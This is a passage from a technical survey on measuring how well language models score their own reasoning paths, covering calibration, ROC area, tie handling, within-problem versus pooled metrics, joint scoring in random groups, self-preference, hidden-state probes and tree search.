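With real models too, the score with the lowest calibration error can be less useful for weighting votes. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate their own reasoning paths in several ways and used the ratings to weight votes. After a standard rescaling, a plain verdict of 0 or 1 had the lowest calibration error, 0.005, but it reduced the number of paths needed for a given accuracy by only 10%. The probability the model assigned to a verdict of 1 had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but reduced the number of paths by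 46%.

The prompt's wording also matters. If it asks the evaluator to rate quality from 1 to 10, a 9 does not mean 90% certainty, and a large calibration error may only mean that dividing by ten was the wrong way to convert scores to probabilities.

### Discrimination and the final pick

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. To draw the curve, the developer plots, for each threshold, the share of correct paths that score at or above it against the share of wrong paths that do. In the example, two of the three correct paths and one of the two wrong ones score at least 9. Lowering the threshold to 8 adds the third correct path, and lowering it to 7 adds the other wrong one. Connecting these points with straight lines, starting from the origin, gives an area of 0.667 under the curve.

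The area has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct path scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. The example has 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs:

| Pair (correct, wrong) | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | 9, 9 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 9, 9 | 0.5 |
| C, D | 8, 9 | 0 |
| A, E | 9, 7 | 1 |
| B, E | 9, 7 | 1 |
| C, E | 8, 7 | 1 |

The total is 4 out of 6. A perfect evaluator gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

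With many problems, the developer computes this area for each one and averages the results, leaving out problems whose paths are all correct or all wrong because they have no pairs to compare. The average can weight every problem equally or every pair equally. Weighting pairs equally gives more influence to problems with a more even mix of correct and wrong paths. Among 30 paths, a problem with 15 correct ones has 225 pairs, while a problem with one correct path has 29. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.615 with equal weight for problems and 0.583 with equal weight for pairs, on the same data.

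Best-of-N selection uses only the top of the ranking, so the accuracy of the pick must be measured separately. When k paths tie for the top score and c of them are correct, a random choice among them is correct with probability c/k. This extends a rule that Xin and colleagues use for tests with a single best candidate, where a tie among k candidates counts as 1/k. In the example the probability is 2/3, which equals the area under the curve only by coincidence. If E had scored 8 instead of 7, the area would drop to 3.5/6, but the probability would still be 2/3.

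An accuracy of 67% is hard to interpret without knowing how well random and perfect selection would do. Choosing one of the five paths at random succeeds 60% of the time and perfect selection always succeeds, so choosing by score achieved (0.667 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or one sixth, of the possible gain over chance. This fraction, called recovery, is 0 for an evaluator no better than chance and 1 for one that always finds the best path. Problems with no correct path should not count against an evaluator, since no choice could succeed.

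If a system uses the scores to weight votes, it needs a test of whether the weighted vote picks the correct answer. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, four of five paths give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth gives the correct answer and scores 2. The scores rank the correct path above the others, but the wrong answer wins the vote 4 to 2.

### Why problems must be kept apart

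A single area under the ROC curve or correlation, computed over the pooled paths for all problems, can be high even if the scores don't separate correct from incorrect paths within each problem. Most pairs in the pool come from different problems, and a score can order those pairs correctly just by being higher on easy problems.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. The pooled area under the curve is 0.9, which looks excellent, but the area within each question is exactly 0.5 because every answer to it ties. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

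pooled area = λ × (area within problems) + (1 − λ) × (area between problems)

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. In the two-question example, it is 18 out of 100. It shrinks as the number of problems grows. If a test has only one path per problem, λ is zero, and the test can't show whether the scores help in choosing between paths for the same problem.

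In their data from five models on mathematics and science questions, Zhou and colleagues found that about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. They measured the model's certainty from its token probabilities while it wrote, without asking it for a score. The best of their four measures reached 0.799 on the pooled pairs but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The gap can be wider. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a pooled area of 0.945 for a predictor based only on each task's difficulty, with no information about the attempt. Predictors that used the attempt had pooled areas of 0.732 to 0.752, but within tasks they were at or barely above chance (0.498 to 0.542).

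*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this harms best-of-N selection. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and four answers to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with a reference quality score stored with each answer.

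The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all 20,000 answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). GPT-5's top-scored answer was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick, and recovery was 21%.

To explain the difference, Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

score = average for the prompt + deviation of this answer from that average

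The first part is the same for all four answers, so it can't influence which one wins. It nevertheless accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the overall correlation can be divided up as well:

0.47 ≈ √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27

The second term is only about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have better answers on average. If GPT-5 had kept its average score for each prompt but ranked the four answers at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

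Landesberg also calculates the recovery expected in an ideal case. Suppose the quality O of each answer follows a standard normal distribution and the evaluator's score is S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is independent standard normal noise. Then ρ is the within-prompt correlation, and an answer with score S has expected quality ρS. S has the same distribution as O, so the highest score among n answers is on average as large as the highest quality. The average quality of the picked answer is therefore ρ times that of the best one, so recovery equals ρ. A correlation of 0.27 would give 27% recovery. The actual recovery was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the difference partly to ties, since about two thirds of the pairs within a prompt had equal scores.

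Results on mathematics are a useful check because the reference scores for everyday requests are themselves uncertain. For 512 problems with 32 solutions each, marked correct or incorrect, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. Pooling the problems inflated the correlation less here because 70% of the variation in correctness was within problems. A pilot with 24 prompts, where all four answers came from one model as they would in self-scoring, had a higher overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The exact figures mean little with so few prompts, but a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee good picks.

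The choice of candidates can distort even a test that analyzes each problem separately. Landesberg's data included a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt. Adding it to the comparison raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the other four. Test paths should therefore come from the model that will write them in practice.

Paths for the same problem resemble each other, so the margin of error depends more on the number of problems than on the number of paths. The standard way to estimate it is to resample whole problems with replacement, recompute the result each time, and take the range that covers 95% of the results. Landesberg did this 1,000 times. For 5,000 prompts, the range for recovery was 19% to 23%. An estimate that used reference scores for only a tenth of the prompts had a range of 17% to 29%. A test on a few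 hundred problems can therefore distinguish a useless evaluator from a good one, but not two similar evaluators.

### Recalibration and the order of the paths

If paths scored 9 are correct only two times in three, a developer can recalibrate the scores by replacing each one with a better estimate of the probability that the path is correct. Recalibration takes little compute and is often worthwhile, but it doesn't help best-of-N selection if the function f that maps old scores to new ones is strictly increasing. In that case, S₁ > S₂ implies f(S₁) > f(S₂) and equal scores stay equal, so the same path, or the same set of tied paths, still has the highest score.

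Suppose a developer maps 7 to 0.3, 8 to 0.6 and 9 to 0.7 in the example:

| Measure | Score divided by ten | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability (accuracy is 0.60) | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.184 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Chance that the pick is correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Landesberg tested this on five evaluators from four companies, using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, and recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

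Isotonic curves can change recovery only because they can have flat stretches, which merge neighboring scores. In the running example, where the 8 was right and one of the 9s was wrong, the method would assign 0.75 to both scores. C would then tie for the top score, and a random pick from the tie would be right three times in four. That result is an accident of having only five data points, and on new problems, merging an 8 with a 9 is as likely to discard a useful distinction as to help.

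A recalibration that also uses other features of a path can change the order of the paths. Landesberg added answer length, which broke many ties, though often in the wrong direction. Recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

Recalibration leaves only picking and ranking unchanged. It changes which paths pass a fixed threshold, and it can change a weighted vote, because the totals depend on the size of the scores. In the vote that the wrong answer won 4 to 2, raising each score of 2 to 5 and keeping each 1 would make the correct answer win 5 to 4.

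*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) examines the opposite case, where scores put the items in the right order but are too high or too low. In its opening example, a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. An evaluator rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker would accept three and the evaluator none.

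One study compared 33 evaluator set-ups with 4,501 ratings by people experienced in the relevant occupation. The workers found 61.1% of the AI-written responses acceptable, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. How accurately a set-up ranked responses revealed little about how high its scores were. Claude Opus 4.7 and a model fine-tuned on worker ratings ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly (0.595 and 0.596), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. A set-up could also match the workers' average score closely and still accept too many responses. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high, but its scores were bunched near the threshold and it accepted 78.4% of the responses.

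Recalibrating the scores on workers' ratings removed nearly all of the average error, but the recalibrated scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. A constant fitted to the same ratings estimated the overall acceptance rate about as well as the evaluators did. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance is disagreement between people.

### How ties are counted

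When a correct path and a wrong path get the same score, the program has to choose between them at random, and it picks the correct one half the time. The area under the curve therefore counts such a tie as half a success. Other common measures treat ties differently, which can reverse the conclusion about whether an evaluator's scores track correctness.

Some measures leave ties out. In the running example, four pairs remain and three are in the right order, so accuracy is 75%. Leaving ties out becomes more misleading the more often an evaluator ties. In the study by Lyu and Thompson, Llama-3.3-70B gave different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs that workers had ordered. It was right on 63.1% of those, but with half credit for ties its accuracy was 50.7%. For GPT-5 in Landesberg's test, giving ties half credit lowered agreement from 67.6% to 55.2%. Anyone who reports accuracy without ties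 should also report the share of pairs that were not tied.

Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, has the same problem in a less obvious form. It starts from the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. Tau-a divides this by the number of all pairs. Tau-b divides it by

√((pairs not tied by the evaluator) × (pairs not tied in the reference))

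so an evaluator that ties often has its result divided by a smaller number. Gondara and colleagues give a small example. The true order is a, b, c, and the evaluator accepts a and b and rejects c. Two pairs are in the right order and one is tied, so tau-a is 2/3, while tau-b is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. A program that uses these verdicts still picks a only half the time.

This affected their comparison of scoring formats. For DeepSeek, tau-b was higher for accept-or-reject verdicts than for 0–100 scores (0.55 against 0.52), which would make the coarsest format the best. But tau-a was far lower for the verdicts (0.22 against 0.38), and they were also worse at finding the top response. Gondara and colleagues recommend tau-a, Somers' D, or the rate of correct top picks. Somers' D divides by the number of pairs that the reference puts in order. When the reference is simply correct or incorrect,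 Somers' D is twice the area under the curve minus 1. In the running example, it is (3 − 1)/6 = 1/3. Somers' D is easier to interpret than tau-a with such a reference, because tau-a can't reach 1 when two correct paths never count as a pair in the right order.

Other measures count every tie as an error, and these reward an evaluator for avoiding ties even when it has nothing to base the order on. Suppose a developer adds a distinct-score instruction, a line in the prompt that forbids equal scores for the same problem, and the evaluator responds by ordering A, B and D at random while keeping all three above C and E. The two pairs A–D and B–D used to count as two errors. After the change, each is wrong half the time, so they produce one error on average:

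| Treatment of ties | With ties | Ties broken at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as an error | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| A tie counts as half | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| Ties are left out | 3/4 | 4/6 |
| Chance that the pick is correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Breaking ties at random adds no information and doesn't improve the pick, but accuracy rises under one measure and falls under another. Only a measure that gives ties half credit correctly shows no change. In general, if a share t of the correct–incorrect pairs is tied, random tie-breaking lowers the error rate by t/2 under a measure that counts ties as errors. Two thirds of the pairs are tied in Landesberg's data, so the apparent improvement would be 33 percentage points.

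Some published measures give no credit when a wrong and a correct solution get the same score. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking error of a model that scores its own solutions with a "greater than or equal to" sign, so such a tie counts as a full error. The paper averages scores over repeated calls, which makes ties rarer, and some of the decline in error with more calls may come only from having fewer ties. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives credit only for a strictly higher score, but it gives 0.5 as the result of random guessing, which is true only if there are no ties. The formula of Taubenfeld and colleagues also requires a strictly higher score, but their result of 52.2% for a plain 0-or-1 verdict, which must tie often, suggests that they gave ties half credit in practice.

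*GenRubric* (2026) uses a stricter rule to compare scores from a generated rubric with scores from an expert's rubric. A pair counts as correct only if both rubrics put it in the same order or both tie it. Forbidding ties would gain credit on pairs that the expert ordered and lose it on pairs that the expert tied. This rule is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce an expert's judgments, including that two answers are equally good. When the aim is to pick a correct path, the test should leave out pairs in which both paths are correct or both are wrong.

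## What tests of self-scoring have found

Models that score their own answers do better than chance but approve many of their own mistakes. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) measured this with GPT-4 in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. The model answered competition problems from the MATH dataset, then judged its answers in three formats. It replied with a single word or number, without explaining its reasoning, and the researchers averaged several replies per answer.

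| Format | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 99.5% | 14.9% | 61.3% |
| Probability | 88.6% | 11.5% | 53.7% |

These figures imply that about 55% of the answers were correct, so an evaluator that approved everything would have been right slightly more often than GPT-4 was with probabilities. The result for the 1–10 scale depends on the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect", so it may understate how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If wrong answers mostly got an 8 and correct ones a 10, a higher cut-off would catch more mistakes, and best-of-N selection, which needs no cut-off, would work well.

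Reasoning before the verdict barely helped GPT-4. On 160 answers by GPT-3.5, half of them correct, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 78.75% to 79.375%, or one more answer judged correctly. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they reply, and the scoring format seems to matter less for such evaluators. In the study by Son and colleagues, averaged yes-or-no verdicts and 1–10 scores produced similar rankings.

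### How far selection falls short

Buvanesh and colleagues ran the most detailed test with recent models. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each generated 128 paths per problem and rated them from 1 to 10. The problems came from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming tasks), and a set of reasoning puzzles.

A perfect evaluator would succeed on every problem where at least one of the 128 paths is correct. With the scoring method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, accuracy leveled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below this limit across the six combinations of model and benchmark. When GPT-OSS-20B scored its programs with an earlier pairwise method, going from 8 to 128 paths raised accuracy but raised the limit more, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 11.

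To find the cause, they split ranking error into a part that changes from run to run and a part that doesn't. Ranking error is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong path in which the wrong path scores at least as high as the correct one.

Take one such pair. Let Z be 1 if the wrong path scores at least as high and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that Z is 1 when the program runs the whole scoring procedure afresh. The average of Z is then p. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Therefore

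p = p² + p(1 − p)

ranking error = squared bias + variance

The ideal value of p is 0, so the bias, or distance from the ideal, equals p. Averaging the squared bias and the variance over all pairs splits the total ranking error into the same two parts. If both orders of a pair are equally likely, p is 0.5, and the error is 0.25 squared bias and 0.25 variance. If the wrong path always ranks higher, p is 1 and all of the error is bias.

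Bias as a share of the total error is the probability that a pair ranked wrongly in one run will be ranked wrongly again in a second, independent run. Since ties count as errors here, some of these repeated errors may be ties, such as two paths that both get a 10 in every call.

### What repetition can and can't fix

Repeated scoring makes the order of two paths more stable, whether or not it is the right order. Suppose the ratings of each path vary with a standard deviation of 2, and the long-run averages of a correct and a wrong path are one point apart. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the wrong path wins this often:

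| Path with the higher long-run average | One rating per path | Average of 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 36% | 6% |
| The wrong one | 64% | 94% |

Averaging lowers the ranking error in the first case and raises it in the second, although variance falls from 0.23 to 0.05 in both. If the two cases were equally common, the ranking error would stay at 50% however many ratings the program collected. In practice the first case is more common, so the error falls at first and then levels off. This explains why bias drops during the first few rounds of scoring even though the evaluator's assessment of each path stays the same.

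Buvanesh and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. They fitted the curve a + b/√M to the variance after M rounds, where a is the variance approached with unlimited scoring. By this estimate, bias would eventually make up 91% to 99% of the error. This extrapolation is plausible because two paths with different long-run averages must settle into a fixed order after enough rounds.

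The errors are also concentrated in particular pairs. When Qwen3.5-4B scored its own programs, its ranking error after 20 rounds was 0.23 and its squared bias was 0.18. If each pair had the same 23% chance of being misordered, the squared bias would be about 0.05. So the model ranks most pairs correctly nearly every time and a minority wrongly nearly every time.

Larger models have this problem too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and compared summaries of them. Its picks leveled off about 9 points below the limit, and again variance fell while bias held steady. Newer models could still gain a lot from better selection. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 13.0 points higher than its success rate on a single attempt. For Claude Fable 5.1, the difference is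 20.9 points.

### Scoring in random groups

Since repetition can't remove bias, Buvanesh and colleagues changed what the evaluator sees. Their method, SCORPIO, is a form of joint scoring:

1. The program shuffles the 128 paths and cuts the list into 32 groups of four.
2. The evaluator sees one group per call, compares the four paths, writes out its checks and rates each path from 1 to 10.
3. The program shuffles the paths again, forms new groups and repeats the scoring.
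4. It averages each path's ratings over all rounds and keeps the path with the highest average.

Scoring N paths in groups of K over M rounds takes M × N / K calls. Three rounds take 96 calls, compared with 384 for pointwise scoring. Shuffling also moves each path to different places in the prompt, which should average out some of the position bias.

On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the better of pointwise scoring and a pairwise tournament, and it matched that method's peak at 17% to 41% lower total cost. On programming tasks, all three methods reached similar peaks. Under SCORPIO's prompt, equal ratings imply a tie, so the evaluator was free to give them. These results are therefore better evidence for joint scoring than Agent Alpha's, because Agent Alpha's joint prompt also discouraged identical scores.

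One contest problem shows how comparison can reveal a mistake. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. There are two solutions, with products of 576 and 1/576. GPT-OSS-20B found the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 paths, but in 67 paths it assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and answered 576. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer.

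One of these wrong paths got a 10 in 19 of 20 calls when scored alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 calls when scored in random groups of four. In one of those 17 calls, the evaluator identified that the final answers differed, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and found that they didn't. The other three group ratings must have averaged at least 6, since all 20 averaged 2.60. About one in seven of this path's random groups would contain only paths that answer 576, so the evaluator would have no differing answers to compare, which may explain the three high ratings.

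Joint scoring therefore depends on some of the paths avoiding the shared mistake. Pointwise scoring can't use disagreement between paths, and averaging twenty calls would still have given the 10.

Buvanesh and colleagues also compared scoring paths in groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with the same budget. Scoring one path at a time gave the highest bias. Larger groups reduced variance faster, because each call rates more paths and so the same budget allows more ratings of each path. But on programming tasks, groups of eight gave more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because eight programs are too many to check carefully in one call. They chose groups of four.

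Random grouping also has a drawback. On programming tasks, SCORPIO had higher bias than the rival tournament, which pairs paths with similar scores. Such paths are harder to tell apart, so the tournament's rankings varied more between runs, but comparing them can focus the evaluator on the differences that matter.

### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Evaluators often favor text they wrote themselves, a tendency called self-preference. This is a fault only if the favored text is worse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and short programs, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The study measured harm using only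 pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. For example, if exactly one answer is correct in each of 100 pairs, the model's own answer might be the correct one in 95. If it prefers its own answer in 93 of those 95 pairs and in 4 of the other 5, then 93 of its 97 preferences for its own answer are correct.

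The first figure is little evidence of skill at judging, since a model that always voted for itself in this example would be justified 95% of the time. The same problem affects the study's evidence that better solvers are better judges. Across the eleven models, accuracy at the task correlated with accuracy as a judge at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programs. But one of the two answers was always the judge's own, so a good solver could score well as a judge just by voting for itself.

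Buvanesh and colleagues provide better evidence because they kept the paths the same and changed only the evaluator. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the paths, and after 20 rounds of group scoring the results were:

| Task | Evaluator | Ranking error | Accuracy of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 0.17 | 67.6% |
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-4B (itself) | 0.23 | 57.0% |
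| Programming | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.13 | 71.6% |

The larger Qwen3.5-9B also did better than the 4B model, so at least part of the gain comes from ability rather than from switching model families. An equally good evaluator can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. On the programming tasks, Google's small Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of all pairs and Qwen alone on 6.2%.

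Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at grading it. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four leading models graded solutions to high-school exam problems using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's mark to 67.6% of the solutions written by language models, but to only 37.7% of those written by real students. Two human graders agreed exactly on 82% of a sample of the student solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the expert on only 37.4% of the model-written solutions. Familiar text seems easier for models to grade, which could help with self-scoring, but the models in this test weren't grading their own work.

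When a model scores its own paths, a general preference for its own style would raise all the scores without changing their order. The ranking becomes less accurate when the evaluator makes the same mistake as some of the paths, as with the 67 paths that answered 576. The 86% figure may also reflect such mistakes more than self-preference, because a model that judges its wrong answer correct has reason to reject the right one.

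In the self-preference study, models preferred their own wrong answers most often when they gave a verdict immediately. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate, and related models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. By contrast, reasoning gained GPT-4 only one more correct answer in 2024.

### What the model's internal states reveal

A model may contain information about a path's correctness that its written score doesn't reflect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They split long reasoning paths from six open models where phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" signaled a new line of thought. Another model found the intermediate answer in each piece and marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers then trained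 a probe, a small classifier, to predict this mark from the hidden state at the end of the piece. In many cases the best probe was just a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers.

The probes were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. They also distinguished correct from incorrect cases fairly well overall. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the area under the ROC curve was 0.82 on school mathematics and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles.

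Low calibration error alone is weak evidence that a score tracks correctness, since a constant prediction can also achieve it. About 77% of the Llama model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so a constant prediction of 0.77 would have a Brier score of about 0.18. The probe's Brier score was 0.14, a modest improvement.

Calibration also worsened on harder problems. When a probe trained on MATH predicted correctness on AIME, a more difficult contest, its calibration error rose to 0.28. A developer would therefore need marked examples of the kind of problem the system will face.

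The probes could save computation. On MATH, stopping the Llama model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85 of being correct cut the number of tokens by about 24% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88.2% compared with 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the number of tokens fell by 19%. The model had often kept reasoning after its hidden states already indicated a correct answer.

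The probe results are weaker evidence about picking the best of several paths for one problem, because their areas under the curve pool answers to many problems. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly and found that predictors that looked strong across questions did much worse at ranking correct and incorrect paths for the same question. Much of what the hidden states encode may therefore be how hard the problem is.

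*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tried to rule this out by balancing its samples for difficulty. Its probes could still predict success from the first few tokens of reasoning. Few errors can have occurred by that point, so the signal probably reflects whether the model has a workable approach to the problem. That could help a program decide how many paths to write, but not which of two finished paths to keep.

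These results don't show that a probe does better than a written score at the same task, because the 2025 probing study didn't ask its models to rate the answers and Buvanesh and colleagues didn't probe their models.

### Stated confidence and trained scores

Developers can also have a model state its confidence as part of its answer, which saves a separate call to an evaluator. One prompt in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asks for an integer from 0 to 9 after the final answer, and another asks for low, medium or high. But the model then states its confidence right after arguing for the answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning makes a path more internally consistent, and that this raises the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

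This is compatible with the finding that reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. In that case, the evaluator reasoned about two competing answers, while a model that writes a single path may only be adding more arguments for it.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model stated low confidence for most of its errors after training, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The analysis suggests that the pretrained model already had information about when it was likely to be wrong, and that training mainly improved how it put that information into words.

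*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before and after reasoning, with a different target for each estimate. The first should predict how often the model solves the question, and the second should predict whether this particular answer is correct. The method improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy. Only the second estimate can help choose between reasoning paths for the same question.

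Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained models to add integer scores from 0 to 9 to their answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The models were trained to match the scores that GPT-5.4 gives the same answers. The questions were open-ended requests without an answer key, so even the correctness score is only a prediction of GPT-5.4's rating.

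Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers a request and scores itself, and reinforcement learning rewards both a good answer and an accurate prediction:

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (1 − average error / 9)²

Quality is the average of GPT-5.4's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The average error is the gap between the model's own scores and GPT-5.4's, averaged over all five attributes. Squaring penalizes large disagreements more heavily. If the model fails to produce five readable scores, the reward is −1 however good the answer is.

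In the second phase, the program replaces the model's scores with GPT-5.4's and trains the model to predict only the score tokens, not the answer. It picks examples evenly from low, middle and high scores, because otherwise the model could do well by always predicting common values.

After 15 such cycles on 160 requests, Qwen3-4B's score on the second half of the reward formula, which the study calls calibration, rose from 0.632 to 0.731 on held-out requests. Its average error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. A version trained with only the first phase reached 0.675 after about 5,000 requests. The gain remained when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, so the model had not just learned GPT-5.4's habits.

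The study's title refers to the skill that the model had before training. GPT-5.4's score was among the untrained model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random from ten. This is weaker evidence than it seems because judges' scores cluster, so a model that always gave 5 to 9 the highest probabilities would also beat 50% if most of the scores were high. The results after training are more convincing because the trained model's predictions stayed accurate for both low and high scores. The within-problem test would still be needed to show whether such scores can pick out the correct path among several attempts at one problem.

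### Partial paths and the accuracy that search needs

A search is worth the computation only if its scores on partial paths are accurate enough. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy needed by simulating evaluators of different quality. Each simulated evaluator had access to the right answer. It returned the true score with a set probability and otherwise reversed it, so that a 1 became a 0. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics, and the researchers compared tree search with best-of-N selection from five complete programs.

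Tree search did worse than best-of-N selection when the judge's accuracy was set at 80% or lower. At 90%, it improved sharply and pulled ahead. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. CodeLlama's accuracy was far below 90% when it judged its own programs. It gave the correct program of a pair the higher score 58.2% of the time on one set of database queries, 49.4% on a harder set and 62.2% on mathematics.

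Accuracy on the two query sets rose substantially, to 83.6% and 79.6%, when the evaluator also saw what each query returned and the program rejected any query that failed to run. Even so, tree search didn't do significantly better than best-of-N selection with any real evaluator in the study.

At the opposite extreme, Wang, Jain and colleagues tried a random evaluator in Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24. Success fell to zero, from 74% with GPT-4 as the evaluator, even though GPT-4 still wrote all the steps. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator did far less damage, as Yao and colleagues had also found. Success was 68%, at about a fifth of the cost. On this puzzle, the search needs some ability to recognize dead ends, but not the best evaluator available.

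Evaluators have improved since 2024, and some newer searches also give them an easier task. In the search by Buvanesh and colleagues, each path grows by up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The evaluator then rates four unfinished paths together, scoring each on its chance of reaching a correct answer within its remaining token budget, with 5 meaning about 50%. The program drops the lowest-scoring quarter. This cycle repeats for up to four stages, after which the surviving paths run to completion.

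On programming tasks, this search beat two others, one that used a trained evaluator and one that used the probabilities of the tokens in each path. It beat the better of the two by 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and by 12 with Qwen3.5-4B. On the mathematics contest AIME 2024, where the models already did well, the search that used token probabilities did about as well and needed no extra calls. Rating each group three times instead of once raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

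Qwen3.5-4B did this even though it ranked only 77% of pairs of its own complete programs correctly, below the 90% threshold from 2024. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the type of search probably matters too. The 2024 program always continued the single best partial path, while the new one drops only the worst quarter, so it can tolerate more errors. The new results only compare one search with another, so they don't show that search is a better use of money than scoring complete paths.

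The same tolerance helps when a program combines old solutions into new ones. Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly gives the model several of its earlier solutions to improve on. On one programming task, 5.8% of the first 128 solutions contained a forbidden request to run code. After ten rounds, 40% did, because the model kept copying the mistake. When the program scored the solutions after each round and passed only the higher-scoring half to the next, such requests almost disappeared and accuracy on the task rose from 40% to 87%.

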